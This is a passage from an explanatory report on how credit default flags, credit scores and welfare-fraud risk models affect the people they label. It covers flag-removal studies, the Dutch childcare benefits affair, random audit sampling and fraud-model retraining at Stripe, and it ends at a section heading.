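The size of the debt probably matters too. The average balance on the Mexican card was about 1,200 pesos at the start, while cardholders with formal jobs earned about 10,000 pesos a month. If default depends on how much money borrowers pay in interest, as the comparison with job loss suggests, the same rise in the rate would increase default more on a car loan or a mortgage. The experiment only lowered rates from their usual level, and people may react more strongly to an increase. It also included only cardholders who had kept up their payments for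 six months, and it can't show what happens to applicants who are refused credit.

Rates may matter more to people who have already fallen behind. Aydın (2024), in *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates*, reports a randomised experiment with 20,944 such borrowers who had unsecured instalment loans at a bank in Türkiye. Some got a cut of 4 percentage points in their annual interest rate, while others were allowed to pay only the interest for three months. The interest-only period prevented one in three defaults in the first month, but delinquency rose again when full payments resumed. The rate cut reduced delinquency more, and the effect lasted, although it lowered the next payment by much less.

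Aydın concludes that many of these borrowers were looking ahead and deciding whether the remaining payments were worth making. This fits the South African finding that promising borrowers cheap future loans improved repayment. But borrowers with few assets, or who were deep in arrears, responded less to the interest rate and more to immediate relief. If a lender labels such borrowers high-risk, it may prevent more defaults by postponing their payments than by lowering their rate.

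## What default flags on credit files do to borrowers

The interest-rate experiments included only people who already had a loan or a card, but a recorded default can stop someone from getting credit at all. Employers sometimes look at it too. The record is usually an accurate account of missed payments or bankruptcy. It becomes a risk label when a lender or employer uses it to predict what the person will do next.

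US law requires these flags to expire. Credit bureaus (the companies that collect repayment records) must drop most defaults after seven years and bankruptcies after ten at most. Sweden allows three years for most defaults and Brazil fifteen (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019, *Bad Credit, No Problem?*). On the day a flag disappears, the borrower has the same income and habits as the day before, so a sudden change in how others treat the borrower must come from the label. Over longer periods, people recover from a bankruptcy anyway, so researchers need a comparison group whose flags stayed in place.

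### How a flag enters the score, and who sees it

The usual American credit score ranks people by the chance that they will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The formulas are trade secrets, but the scoring industry attributes about 35% of the variation in scores to payment history. A bankruptcy flag enters the formula directly. When it disappears, the score rises by about 9 points from an average of 594, and the implied default risk falls from 32% to about 29%, although the borrower hasn't changed.

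American lenders usually see both a person's credit score and the file it is based on, while employers usually get a version of the file without the score. In Sweden, lenders can see how many unpaid debts a person has on record, but employers see only whether there are any.

### Credit after the flag has gone

The United States has two main kinds of personal bankruptcy. In Chapter 7, people give up assets above a legal limit and the court cancels most of their debts. In Chapter 13, they first repay part of what they owe over three to five years. Credit bureaus delete Chapter 13 flags after seven years but keep Chapter 7 flags for ten. Dobbie and colleagues used the credit records of roughly 300,000 people to compare how the two groups' finances changed around the seventh year, when only the Chapter 13 group lost its flags.

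Three years after losing the flag, people had $1,328 more in credit card limits than they would otherwise have had, an increase of almost half. They also owed $781 more on their cards. The share with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points in the first year, but only among people whose flags disappeared between 2008 and 2011. Before the financial crisis, subprime lenders were giving mortgages to people with bankruptcies on file, so removing the flag made little difference to whether people had one.

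Other kinds of flag have similar effects. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, found that credit scores and card borrowing rose when bureaus deleted records of bankruptcies and written-off debts. Briones (2025), in *Credit Scars*, studied student loan defaults, which more than one in five American student borrowers experience. Deleting these defaults raised scores by about 15 points from an average of 555, and more people then took out mortgages, car loans and credit cards.

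The flag matters most to people whose files otherwise look good. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed people as their Chapter 7 bankruptcy flags expired in the 1990s. People whose credit scores had been between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the population, which is high for someone who has been bankrupt, moved ahead of another 19% of the population, while those in the bottom tenth hardly moved.

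### Jobs in Sweden and the United States

Until 2003, Sweden's credit registries deleted old defaults only once a year, on 31 December. From October 2003, after a computer upgrade, they deleted each one exactly three years after recording it. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 therefore kept the flag eight months longer than someone who defaulted in February 2001, and neither could have planned for the difference.

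*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) compared such people before and after their flags disappeared. People who had defaulted late in 2000 or late in 2001 kept their flags for about three years whichever year they defaulted, so comparing them showed how much employment would have differed between the two groups for other reasons. The sample was 15,232 people who had used a pawnbroker and had gone at least 20 months without another default.

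Losing the flag about five and a half months earlier raised the share of people in work for the whole year by 2.8 percentage points, from a base of 43%. It also raised annual wages by about $480, or roughly $1,000 for each full year without the flag. The gain in consumer credit was only a quarter as large. The abstract of the published version, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), reports a 3-point effect for a whole extra year with the flag, which would make the monthly effect about half what the earlier figures imply.

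Employers seem to have caused most of this effect. Credit increased only for people who had many unpaid debts deleted, but employment increased by a similar amount whether people had many deleted or few. That makes sense if employers were reacting to the mark, which looks the same for one unpaid phone bill as for ten defaulted loans. But the number of debts wasn't random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

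In the United States, Dobbie and colleagues found that removing bankruptcy flags from people's credit files had almost no effect on jobs. They linked bankruptcy filings to the tax records of about 3.5 million people and could rule out an increase in employment of more than 0.4 percentage points three years after the flag disappeared. The published version of the paper (2020) also describes the effects on employment and earnings as economically small.

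Dobbie and colleagues think that a flag is a worse sign in Sweden because financial trouble is rarer there. They cite surveys in which 20.8% of American households were late on debt payments, while fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and fewer than 1% on another loan. But Bos and Nakamura report a much smaller difference in credit files. In the eight years before the financial crisis, about 9% of Americans and 6% of Swedes had a payment at least six months late on file. If employers see these records, rarity can't do much to explain why a flag would be a worse sign in Sweden.

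The difference is at least as likely to come from the age of the flags and the people who had them. The Swedish flags were three years old and belonged to people with weak attachment to the job market. The American flags were seven years old, and 87.5% of the people whose flags were removed already had formal jobs. A recent bankruptcy might well deter an American employer.

Eleven states have restricted employers' credit checks, but studies of these bans have reached different conclusions. Dobbie and colleagues found that the bans had no effect on people who had been bankrupt. Among the other studies they review, one found that the bans helped unemployed people with money troubles find work. Another found that they made it harder for Black job seekers to find work, possibly because employers who couldn't check individual files relied more on assumptions about groups.

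### Whether borrowers then default

The extra credit people get after their flags are removed could help them recover financially, or it could get them into financial trouble again. Musto compared people whose flags had been removed with people who had never gone bankrupt but had started with the same credit score. Dobbie and colleagues compared people whose flags had been removed with others who had gone bankrupt and still had flags. The two comparisons give different results for credit scores after the first year.

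| Time since the flag disappeared | Musto: difference in score from people who never went bankrupt | Dobbie and colleagues: difference from people still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First year | +9.7 at once, +8.3 after 6 months | +9.4 |
| Second year | −5.9 after 12 months (not significant), −9.9 after 18 months | +5.5 |
| Third year | −5.9 after 24 months (not significant) | +2.2 |

Musto's figures in the table come from only 96 people who lost flags. In a larger sample of 2,888, scores were also lower than expected by September 1997, at least 17 months after the flags had gone. These people owed about $8,200 more than people with the same initial scores and debts, and were more likely to be at least 30 days behind on a payment. Musto's estimate implies that someone who would otherwise have had a 15% chance of being behind had a chance of about 18%.

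Musto concluded that deleting the flag leads to too much credit and therefore to more default. The evidence is strong for more credit but weaker for more default. Former bankrupts might have done worse than other people with the same score even if their flags had stayed. The second comparison in the table avoids this problem, and in it the gain in scores shrinks but doesn't become a loss. Also, only people with debts can pay late, so recorded trouble is likely to rise somewhat whenever more people can borrow.

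Dobbie and colleagues also tested whether deleted flags still had predictive value. Among people with similar earlier scores, those with a deleted bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than people who had never filed, whose rate was 19.3%. For mortgages the difference was 11.1 points, almost double the never-filed rate of 11.7%. The extra borrowing after deletion may have caused part of this, but differences this large suggest that the flag was useful to lenders. It was almost useless to employers, because people with a deleted flag differed from the others by at most 0.9 points in their chance of being in the same job three years later.

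For American borrowers, the bankruptcy flag was a real warning about repayment, and these results give no sign that it was self-fulfilling. It may even have prevented a few defaults by limiting people's credit. The Swedish flag did cause hardship by keeping 2.8 in 100 people out of work, and losing a year's work is serious whether or not they later default. If it raised their chance of default by 7.6 percentage points, as job loss did in the Mexican credit card study, the flag would add only about 0.2 points to the overall default rate.

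### What deletion does to everyone else

When a flag disappears, lenders find it harder to distinguish former defaulters from people who have always paid. Suppose 90 applicants with clean files have a 10% risk of default and 10 applicants with flags have a 40% risk. Without the flags, a lender can only treat all 100 as having a 13% risk, which helps each former defaulter much more than it hurts each of the other applicants.

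In 2012, Chile's government made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, used machine learning to estimate how each borrower's predicted risk changed once lenders could no longer see the defaults. People whose predicted risk fell borrowed 11.8% more, while those whose predicted risk rose borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5% because the second group had accounted for much more of the borrowing to begin with.

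The policy was meant to help poorer borrowers, and it most helped those who had defaulted and had short borrowing histories. It reduced credit most for poorer borrowers with short histories who had not defaulted, because lenders had little other information about them.

In 2017, American credit bureaus deleted tax liens and other public records, except bankruptcies, from credit files. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that card limits rose by 6% for people who had such a record deleted, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where the records had been common.

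Deletion may still be good policy despite losses of this kind. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that deleting bankruptcy flags benefits former bankrupts substantially and reduces total welfare only modestly. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how much more one cares about the people who gain than about those who lose.

### Medical debts that predicted almost nothing

In April 2023, American credit bureaus stopped reporting medical debts of under $500 that had gone to collection agencies. Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, compared people whose debts were just below the limit with people whose debts were just above it. The change removed 61% of the medical collections on file but had no detectable effect on scores, borrowing or repayment over the next two years. They ruled out an average score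 increase of more than about 5.5 points in the first year.

To find out why, Duarte and colleagues trained two versions of a default model, one with medical debts and one without, and found them about equally accurate. Many of the bills were wrong or should have been covered by insurance, and most of what a lender could learn from them was already in the rest of the file. Deleting a flag that adds no information about risk doesn't make safe borrowers look riskier, and the 2025 version of *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* found no harm to other borrowers either, unlike in Chile.

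*Consumer Credit and the Removal of Medical Collections from Credit Reports*, an earlier study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, suggested larger benefits. It found that scores rose by an average of 25 points soon after medical collections came off people's reports between 2012 and 2020. But the study followed people over time, so part of the rise may reflect recovering finances or other old debts expiring at about the same time. The comparison around $500 is more convincing for small debts, though one of the two main scoring companies had already stopped counting medical debts in January 2023. The bureau issued a rule in January 2025 to remove larger medical debts as well, but a federal court struck it down that July.

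### Thin files and misclassified borrowers

Some people with no default on file still can't borrow because their file contains too little information to produce a score. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) cites an official estimate that about 11% of American consumers have no score. These consumers are disproportionately young, poor or from minorities.

A rejected applicant's file stays thin because there is no loan to repay and so no repayment record to show the next lender. The application may also appear on the file as an inquiry, which can slightly lower the applicant's score. A thin file has no flag that will expire, so waiting doesn't help. Even in Musto's study, former bankrupts without a score gained little credit when their flags disappeared.

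Albanesi and Vamossy tested how well credit scores work for people who have them. They built a machine-learning model from the credit files of a million American households, covering 2004 to 2015, to predict the same outcome as a standard score from the same kinds of information. They estimated that the standard score put 41% of consumers in the wrong risk category. The error rate was 26% for people in the safest category, 47% for subprime borrowers and 70% for the near-prime borrowers just above them.

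These errors can be expensive. Among subprime borrowers, 22% behaved like near-prime borrowers, who had a default rate of 22%, compared with 44% for subprime borrowers. A lender who trusted the score would have treated them as about twice as risky as they were. But nobody can observe an individual's true probability of default, so the 41% depends on Albanesi and Vamossy's model being right. The model is imperfect but more accurate than the score, with an average AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.85.

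Their model ranked young and low-income borrowers more favourably, partly because it gave less weight to the length of credit history. A better formula could therefore help some people with thin files. But Duarte and colleagues found that when a file contains little reliable information, even meaningless medical debts can shift the predicted risk. A refused loan also leaves no repayment record for any formula to use.

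### The SCHUFA ruling

People who want to challenge a score can find that nobody takes responsibility for it. In Germany, a lender refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but said the weights were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

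The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if calculating the score didn't count as a decision, there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because the bureau could deny having decided anything and the lender couldn't explain a formula it had never seen.

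Article 22 generally prohibits fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When a contract or consent allows such a decision, the person can still demand human review and contest the result. The Court left the German judges to decide whether national law provided a valid exception for SCHUFA.

In a second ruling the same day, the Court held that a private bureau may not keep records of completed personal insolvencies longer than the public register does. SCHUFA had been keeping them for three years, although Germany's public register deleted them after six months.

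## Welfare fraud flags in the Netherlands and the people they selected

Welfare agencies have to search for most errors in benefit claims, much as police have to search for drug offences. They can also withhold money from people they suspect, so their labels can have both detection and outcome effects. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back money that many could not repay. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

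Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for formal childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on what parents report, and settles the final amount after the year ends. Parents who report the wrong income or hours may have to pay some of it back. In the early 2010s the authority began to focus on fraud, especially after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names. It used several methods to choose whom to check, including lists of unusually large claims, investigations of childcare providers, and an algorithm.

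### A score for every application

From April 2013 to November 2019, a risk classification model scored applications for childcare benefit and rent benefit each month, before the authority paid out. The Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains how it worked. The model compared each application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones and gave it a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Caseworkers then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications by hand as they had time for.

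For childcare benefit, the model used factors such as income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. For rent benefit, one indicator was whether the rent was a multiple of ten euros, probably because a round number suggested that the applicant hadn't copied it from the contract.

The model also used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) ruled this unlawful and discriminatory in its investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. A less obvious indicator was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which officials included to show how long someone had been in the country. According to the ministry's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, half of the people selected for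 a childcare check had a number no more than two years old, while the median for all recipients was 28 years.

The table compares the parents the model selected with all recipients of childcare benefit, using averages for 2015 to 2019.

| Characteristic | Selected parents | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
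| Outstanding benefit debt | €5,588 | €599 |
| Registered as not paying health insurance premiums | 23% | 1% |

Caseworkers decided high-scoring claims by checking them against the legal requirements, and they saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. But new applicants got no money until the check was finished, which sometimes took months. People who already received the benefit kept their old amount while they waited for any increase. The ministry admits that the delay could cause applicants financial trouble.

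### Missing documents counted as errors

About 79,000 people went through these checks between 2014 and 2019, some more than once. The results come from the benefits agency's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

| Result of the check | Childcare benefit (26,054 checks) | Rent benefit (66,828 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 39% | 39% |
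| Reduced | 24% | 29% |
| Unchanged | 30% | 26% |
| Raised | 7% | 6% |

Caseworkers stopped or cut the benefit in almost two thirds of the childcare checks. Many of these decisions show only that a parent hadn't sent the right papers, so the high rate doesn't establish that the model was accurate. The agency later reviewed a sample of case files for *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). In 100 cases where caseworkers had stopped childcare benefit after the model selected the parent, they had sent 92 letters asking for documents. Two parents had replied in full, and 88 had sent nothing or only part of what the letter requested. The law required a reminder before the agency could stop the benefit, but only 6 of the 88 got one.

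Thirty of the 100 parents objected or asked for a review, and 21 of them succeeded. The agency therefore changed its own decision for at least a fifth of the stopped benefits in the sample. The 70% success rate can't be applied to all the decisions, because parents with strong cases were probably more likely to object.

The study mainly tested whether caseworkers treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. It compared 1,200 files from the model with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign of harsher treatment. For childcare benefit, the government later recognised 146 of 500 people selected by the model as victims of the affair, compared with 145 of 500 selected in other ways. This suggests that the checks caused much of the harm, while the model helped determine who faced them. But the agency had also considered the comparison group high-risk,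 so the study can't show how these families would have fared without any check.

### How one check could lead to another

The agency added the results of the checks to the model's training data. If caseworkers recorded an application as incorrect because a parent hadn't answered a letter, the model could learn to recognise people who don't answer letters. A parent with poor Dutch or an unstable address might then get a higher score without being any more likely to claim too much. The ministry acknowledges that caseworkers wrongly corrected benefits when documents were missing or the agency had failed to record them properly, but nobody has established how many of these mistakes went into the training data.

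Debt could also lead to repeated checks. For childcare benefit, the model used no indicator in more of its monthly runs than the amount an applicant already owed. According to the ministry's analysis, these debts could come from earlier corrections. For example, a mother who misses a letter might lose her benefit and have to repay €6,000. That debt can raise her score the next time she reports a change in her working hours, and so lead to another check, even if she fills in the new form perfectly.

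Caseworkers could also mark someone for "different treatment", which sent every later application or change to a caseworker. They did this in 91 of the 100 sampled cases where they had stopped childcare benefit after selection by the model, compared with 51 of 100 in the other checks. Under these rules, one check could lead to further reviews of the same person, but this seems to have had little effect on document requests, since caseworkers later asked for new evidence in only 7 of the 91 cases. The agency has since deleted all marks more than a year old.

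The 26,054 childcare checks involved 20,022 people, so some parents were checked more than once. This could have happened because checks led to further checks, or because a parent's low income and lack of a partner kept producing high scores. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare checked and unchecked parents who were alike before the first check.

The nationality indicator weakened over time, whereas a runaway loop would have strengthened it. As caseworkers checked more applications from people without Dutch nationality, the model received more examples of correct applications, and nationality lost its predictive value. Better information for applicants may also have contributed by reducing their mistakes. The agency removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The model could correct its overestimate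 of non-Dutch applicants' risk because it kept sending them for checks, but they bore the burden of those checks for years.

More officials saw the scores than the ministry first told parliament. The Ministry of Finance admitted in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that officials who screened tips about possible fraud had also seen them. A score based on an old debt could therefore have made a new tip look more credible. However, the accounting firm PwC found in 2023 that the use of scores in joint projects with other bodies had not directly led to corrections or to benefits being stopped.

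### The label "intent or gross negligence"

Parents who couldn't repay a debt could ask for a personal payment plan. Under the plan, they paid what they could afford for two years, and the authority then stopped actively collecting the rest. For three more years, though, it could still deduct the remaining debt from some tax refunds and benefit payments. Parents whom officials blamed for "intent or gross negligence" did not qualify and had to repay everything in equal instalments within 24 months.

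A family that owes €4,000 and can spare €50 a month pays €1,200 over two years under the personal plan. With the label, the same family has to pay about €167 a month, more than three times what it can afford.

The label was separate from the risk score, and officials usually considered it only if the debt exceeded a certain threshold. The government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, reconstructed these thresholds in *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021). The table shows the normal treatment of a parent who owed €4,000 in childcare benefit for a single year.

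| Date of the decision | Rule for childcare debts | Result for a €4,000 debt |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 4 February 2016 | Assess blame above €1,500 | An official decides whether the parent is to blame |
| 5 to 9 February 2016 | Assess blame above €5,000 for one year or €20,000 in total | Personal plan |
| 10 to 22 February 2016 | Apply the label above €3,000 without an assessment | Label |
| 23 February 2016 to 7 November 2019 | Assess blame above €10,000 | Personal plan |

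During those 13 days in February 2016, officials labelled about 990 people. For about 920 of them, officials recorded no reason except the management decision, which was meant to clear a backlog. Some of the 920 may have deliberately claimed too much, but the authority had no basis for saying which ones.

The size of a debt was also poor evidence of intent because the authority's strictness could inflate it. If a parent received €9,000 but had failed to pay €300 of the family's own share of the childcare costs, a proportionate correction would have produced a small debt. Until late 2019, however, a caseworker could demand the whole €9,000, and in mid-February 2016 a debt of that size was enough for the parent to be given the label.

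A similar rule affected people who sought help from a debt counsellor. From March 2015, if a person's debt was above a threshold, software sent an automatic reply that the authority would not cooperate with a settlement. The threshold began at €3,000 and rose to €10,000 by June. The stated grounds were that the person had acted culpably or in bad faith. The counsellor could ask for a review, but the rule shut out the people with the largest debts, who most needed a settlement.

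Officials later applied the label to 2,023 of the 20,022 people the model selected for childcare checks, or about one in ten. For rent benefit, where the debts were much smaller, the share was less than one in a hundred. The figures don't show whether the parents in the childcare group would have got the label if the model had not selected them.

### False accusations and predictions that came true

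The label usually came after the debt, when a parent asked for a payment plan, so it can't have caused the original debt. But it could have made parents fall behind on repayments by tripling what they had to pay each month. The credit experiments in Mexico and Türkiye make this plausible, because default rose at first when required payments went up and fell temporarily when they went down. The audit service studied the authority's procedures rather than families' repayments, though, so the size of this effect is unknown.

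Even if the label caused missed payments, it didn't make the accusation of fraud true. A mother's inability to pay €167 a month in 2017 doesn't mean she committed fraud in 2014. For an innocent parent, the label was a false accusation that also made a separate prediction, that the family would not repay, more likely to come true.

The risk score predicted errors in current applications, and the delay it caused could produce a real error. A parent waiting months for the benefit might be unable to pay the childcare provider. The parent would then be breaking the rule that parents must pay their own share, and a caseworker could stop the benefit. This would be true self-fulfilment, because the parent would have met the conditions if the money had arrived on time. The ministry's admission about financial trouble supports the first step, but there is no count of how many parents went through the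 whole sequence.

Caseworkers recorded more errors among the people they checked most, largely because checking a group more often uncovers more of its mistakes. But when caseworkers treated a missing document as proof that a family wasn't entitled to the benefit, they recorded an error that may not have existed.

### Compensation in 2026

The government set up a separate organisation to compensate the parents. The latest progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), describes the programme's purpose as acknowledging the injustice, compensating families for mistakes and other losses, and helping them move on. More than 69,000 parents had applied, and by the end of 2025 the organisation had assessed every application. Parents it recognises as victims get at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment was €40,400.

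Many families are still seeking compensation for further losses. Another 286 parents submitted such claims between 1 April and 1 June 2026, after the 31 March deadline. In March 2026, the government expected the €11.6 billion it had made available to cover the whole operation.

Of the people the model selected, the government had recognised about 5,500 as victims by January 2024. This isn't a count of false predictions, because parents could also qualify if the rules had treated a genuine mistake too harshly. It also leaves out people who were wrongly checked but never applied for compensation. The compensation scheme is for childcare benefit, while most of the model's checks concerned rent benefit.

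### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Dutch cities, which pay social assistance to people with little or no other income, have used similar models. Until 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients by estimated risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the city's model and training data and published a reconstruction, *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, in 2023. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' impressions, and was trained on 12,707 past investigations.

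The reporters changed the details of hypothetical recipients to see how the score changed. Being a woman, being young, having children or having trouble with Dutch could all raise it. This is good evidence of how the model used those characteristics, but not of whether people who had them broke the rules more often, because the training data covered only people the city had investigated. It also doesn't show that the model's own selections made its scores more skewed over time, although adding the resulting investigations to the training data would have made such a feedback loop possible.

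Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with a model called Smart Check, meant to identify social assistance applications that deserved a closer look. It used only 15 characteristics and left out nationality and gender. An early version still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers gave different weights to the past cases in the training data until the gap shrank.

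The city then tested the model on real applications in 2023. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported the results in 2025. The model was biased again, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

Reweighting can make a model's errors look equal across groups in old investigations, but the errors may not stay equal for new applicants, who may differ from the people caseworkers once chose to investigate. Amsterdam discovered this because it piloted the model and measured the results before adopting it. But a short pilot includes few people from each group, so chance could explain part of the reversal.

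### Why targeted checks can't reveal the overall error rate

Suppose an agency pays benefits to 10,000 people, checks 1,000 of them and finds errors in 300 cases. The error rate among the people it checked is 30%. The overall rate depends on the other 9,000 as well:

overall rate = 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × (rate among the unchecked)

Based on the records alone, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the unchecked people made an error, to 93%, if all of them did. To narrow the range, the agency has to assume something about the unchecked people, usually that they resemble checked people with the same characteristics.

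That assumption fails if caseworkers chose people for reasons that aren't in the model's data. Suppose the 10,000 recipients are 5,000 parents and 5,000 people without children, and 10% of each group have made an error. Caseworkers check parents only after a convincing tip, and find 100 errors in 200 checks. They check people without children routinely, and find 80 errors in 800 checks. A model trained on these records estimates a 50% risk for parents and a 10% risk for the others, although the true error rate is the same in both groups.

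If the agency then follows the model and checks 1,000 more parents without waiting for tips, it will find about 100 errors. The estimated error rate for parents falls from 50% to 17%, because the records now hold 200 errors from 1,200 checks. More checks reduce an overestimate in this way, as probably happened with the Dutch nationality indicator.

An underestimate can last much longer. Suppose caseworkers had happened to check only a few low-risk students, and the model estimated that students almost never make errors. It would then select no students, so the agency would get no new records to correct the estimate, even if 20% of students were claiming too much. Collecting more data through the same selection process wouldn't help, and adding a characteristic such as income wouldn't reliably help either, because the agency still wouldn't know the error rate of unchecked students at any income.

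Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction for patrols that discards more of the incidents found in heavily patrolled areas. It also requires every area to get some patrols. A bank that blocks a card payment faces a harder problem, because the payment never takes place and the bank can't see how it would have turned out.

### How random checks repair the estimate

The remedy is to give everyone some chance of a check and to record that chance. Suppose the agency checks the 400 people with the highest scores and a random 480 of the other 9,600, or one in 20. It finds 120 errors among the 400 and 24 among the 480.

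Each person in the random sample represents 20 people, so the 24 errors imply about 480 in the whole lower-scoring group. Adding the 120 found among the people the model selected gives about 600 errors among the 10,000 recipients, or 6%. Pooling the checks without this weighting would give 144 errors in 880 cases, or 16%. The random sample also shows that the model missed about four fifths of the errors, even though the people it selected had an error rate of 30%.

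Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for errors in the lower-scoring group runs from about 300 to 660. Estimates for particular groups are even less certain. If only 60 of the 480 were students, 3 errors would suggest a rate of 5%, but a true rate of 1% or 13% would also be possible. To get reliable figures for small groups, an agency has to sample more of their members, then give each one less weight in the overall estimate.

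The agency can use the same weights to retrain its model, so that the random cases represent everyone who would otherwise be missing from the training data. The tax authority added some randomly selected applications to the Dutch model's training data over the years. How much they helped depends on how many there were and whether the developers weighted them properly. The ministry's 2022 analysis still recommended random samples or control groups for future models.

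Random checks also let outsiders test for unfairness, as in Sweden. Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, used a model to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to investigate. The benefit goes to parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2017 the agency investigated about 5,000 people selected by the model and about 1,000 picked at random. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed the data in 2024 and found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people with low incomes and people without a university degree.

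The random sample made the Swedish test stronger than the Rotterdam reconstruction. If women make up 60% of the people with errors in a random sample but 75% of the people a model selects, higher error rates can't fully explain their overrepresentation. Without the random sample, an agency could attribute the whole gap to women making more errors. The Swedish data covered only one year, so they don't show whether the skew grew as the model retrained, and a feedback loop there remains an inference.

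### The agencies' case for targeting

The Dutch benefits agency says it can't examine every application by hand, so it still needs some way to choose which ones to check. It also argues that catching an error early spares the family a larger repayment later. That matters most for people with low incomes, who get the largest benefits and can therefore run up the largest debts. Almost 6,000 of the checks that followed selection by the model ended with a higher benefit.

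Targeting can also reduce the number of innocent people who face a check. In the example with 10,000 recipients, the agency found 120 errors by checking 400 high scorers, 280 of whom had done nothing wrong. At an overall error rate of 6%, it would have had to check about 2,000 people at random to find as many errors, and 1,880 of them would have done nothing wrong. A sensible agency might therefore keep most of its checks targeted and use a small random sample to measure what the targeted checks miss.

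The Dutch agency has since developed a new model for rent benefit. It tested the selection criteria with random samples and a statistical analysis of bias before deciding to use the model.

Random selection doesn't correct the mistakes caseworkers make when they check claims. If they record an unanswered letter as an incorrect claim, a random sample will accurately measure how many people don't answer letters, and some of those people will lose money they were entitled to. A second letter or a phone call would help such a parent more than a better sample.

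## Learning from payments that were blocked as fraud

A bank that blocks a card payment never sees how it would have turned out, so the bank's records have the fewest outcomes for the payments it found most suspicious. It still has to train its next fraud model on those records.

### From a score to a dispute

Michael Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018) explained how the payment processor Stripe handled this problem. In a typical fraud, a thief buys stolen card numbers for $5 to $20 each, uses one to order a television, and resells the television. The cardholder eventually notices the charge and disputes it, and the processor takes the money back from the shop. The processor learns from the dispute that the payment was fraudulent.

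A model has to judge a payment long before any dispute arrives, which can take weeks or months. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a current model that scores each payment in real time, using hundreds of risk factors. In Manapat's example, the processor blocks every payment with a score above 50. To allow for the delay in disputes, Stripe left about the most recent 60 days out of its training data. If nobody has disputed an approved payment within that time, the processor treats it as honest.

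### Counting blocked payments as fraud, or leaving them out

Suppose a processor handles 100,000 payments and blocks the 1,000 that its model flags. Of those, 400 are fraudulent and 600 are legitimate, but the processor doesn't know this. Of the 99,000 payments it approves, 200 are fraudulent, and cardholders dispute them.

| Treatment of blocked payments | Frauds in the data | Fraud rate | Share of fraud the model seems to catch |
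|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes, if they were known | 600 | 0.6% | 67% |
| Count them all as fraud | 1,200 | 1.2% | 83% |
| Leave them out | 200 | 0.2% | Unknown |

If the processor counts every blocked payment as fraud, it labels 600 honest purchases as fraud in the data used to train the next model. That model learns to block similar customers, and the processor records those blocks as fraud too. These records make the model look accurate, even though the blocks haven't caused any customer to commit fraud.

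If the processor leaves blocked payments out of the training data, the only frauds the next model learns from are those the old one missed. Manapat warned in the abstract for another talk that such a model will be biased towards this residual fraud. For example, if the old model blocked nearly all fraudulent orders for expensive phones, the new training data will contain mostly honest phone orders, and the new model may approve the next fraudulent one.

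Stripe seems to have had this problem in practice. Manapat said that when Stripe retrained a model after a year of blocking, using the same features and algorithm, the results were much worse. He acknowledged that fraudsters change their behaviour but said this didn't explain such a large decline. He gave no figures, so his account doesn't show how large the problem was.

### A false positive rate that looks stable

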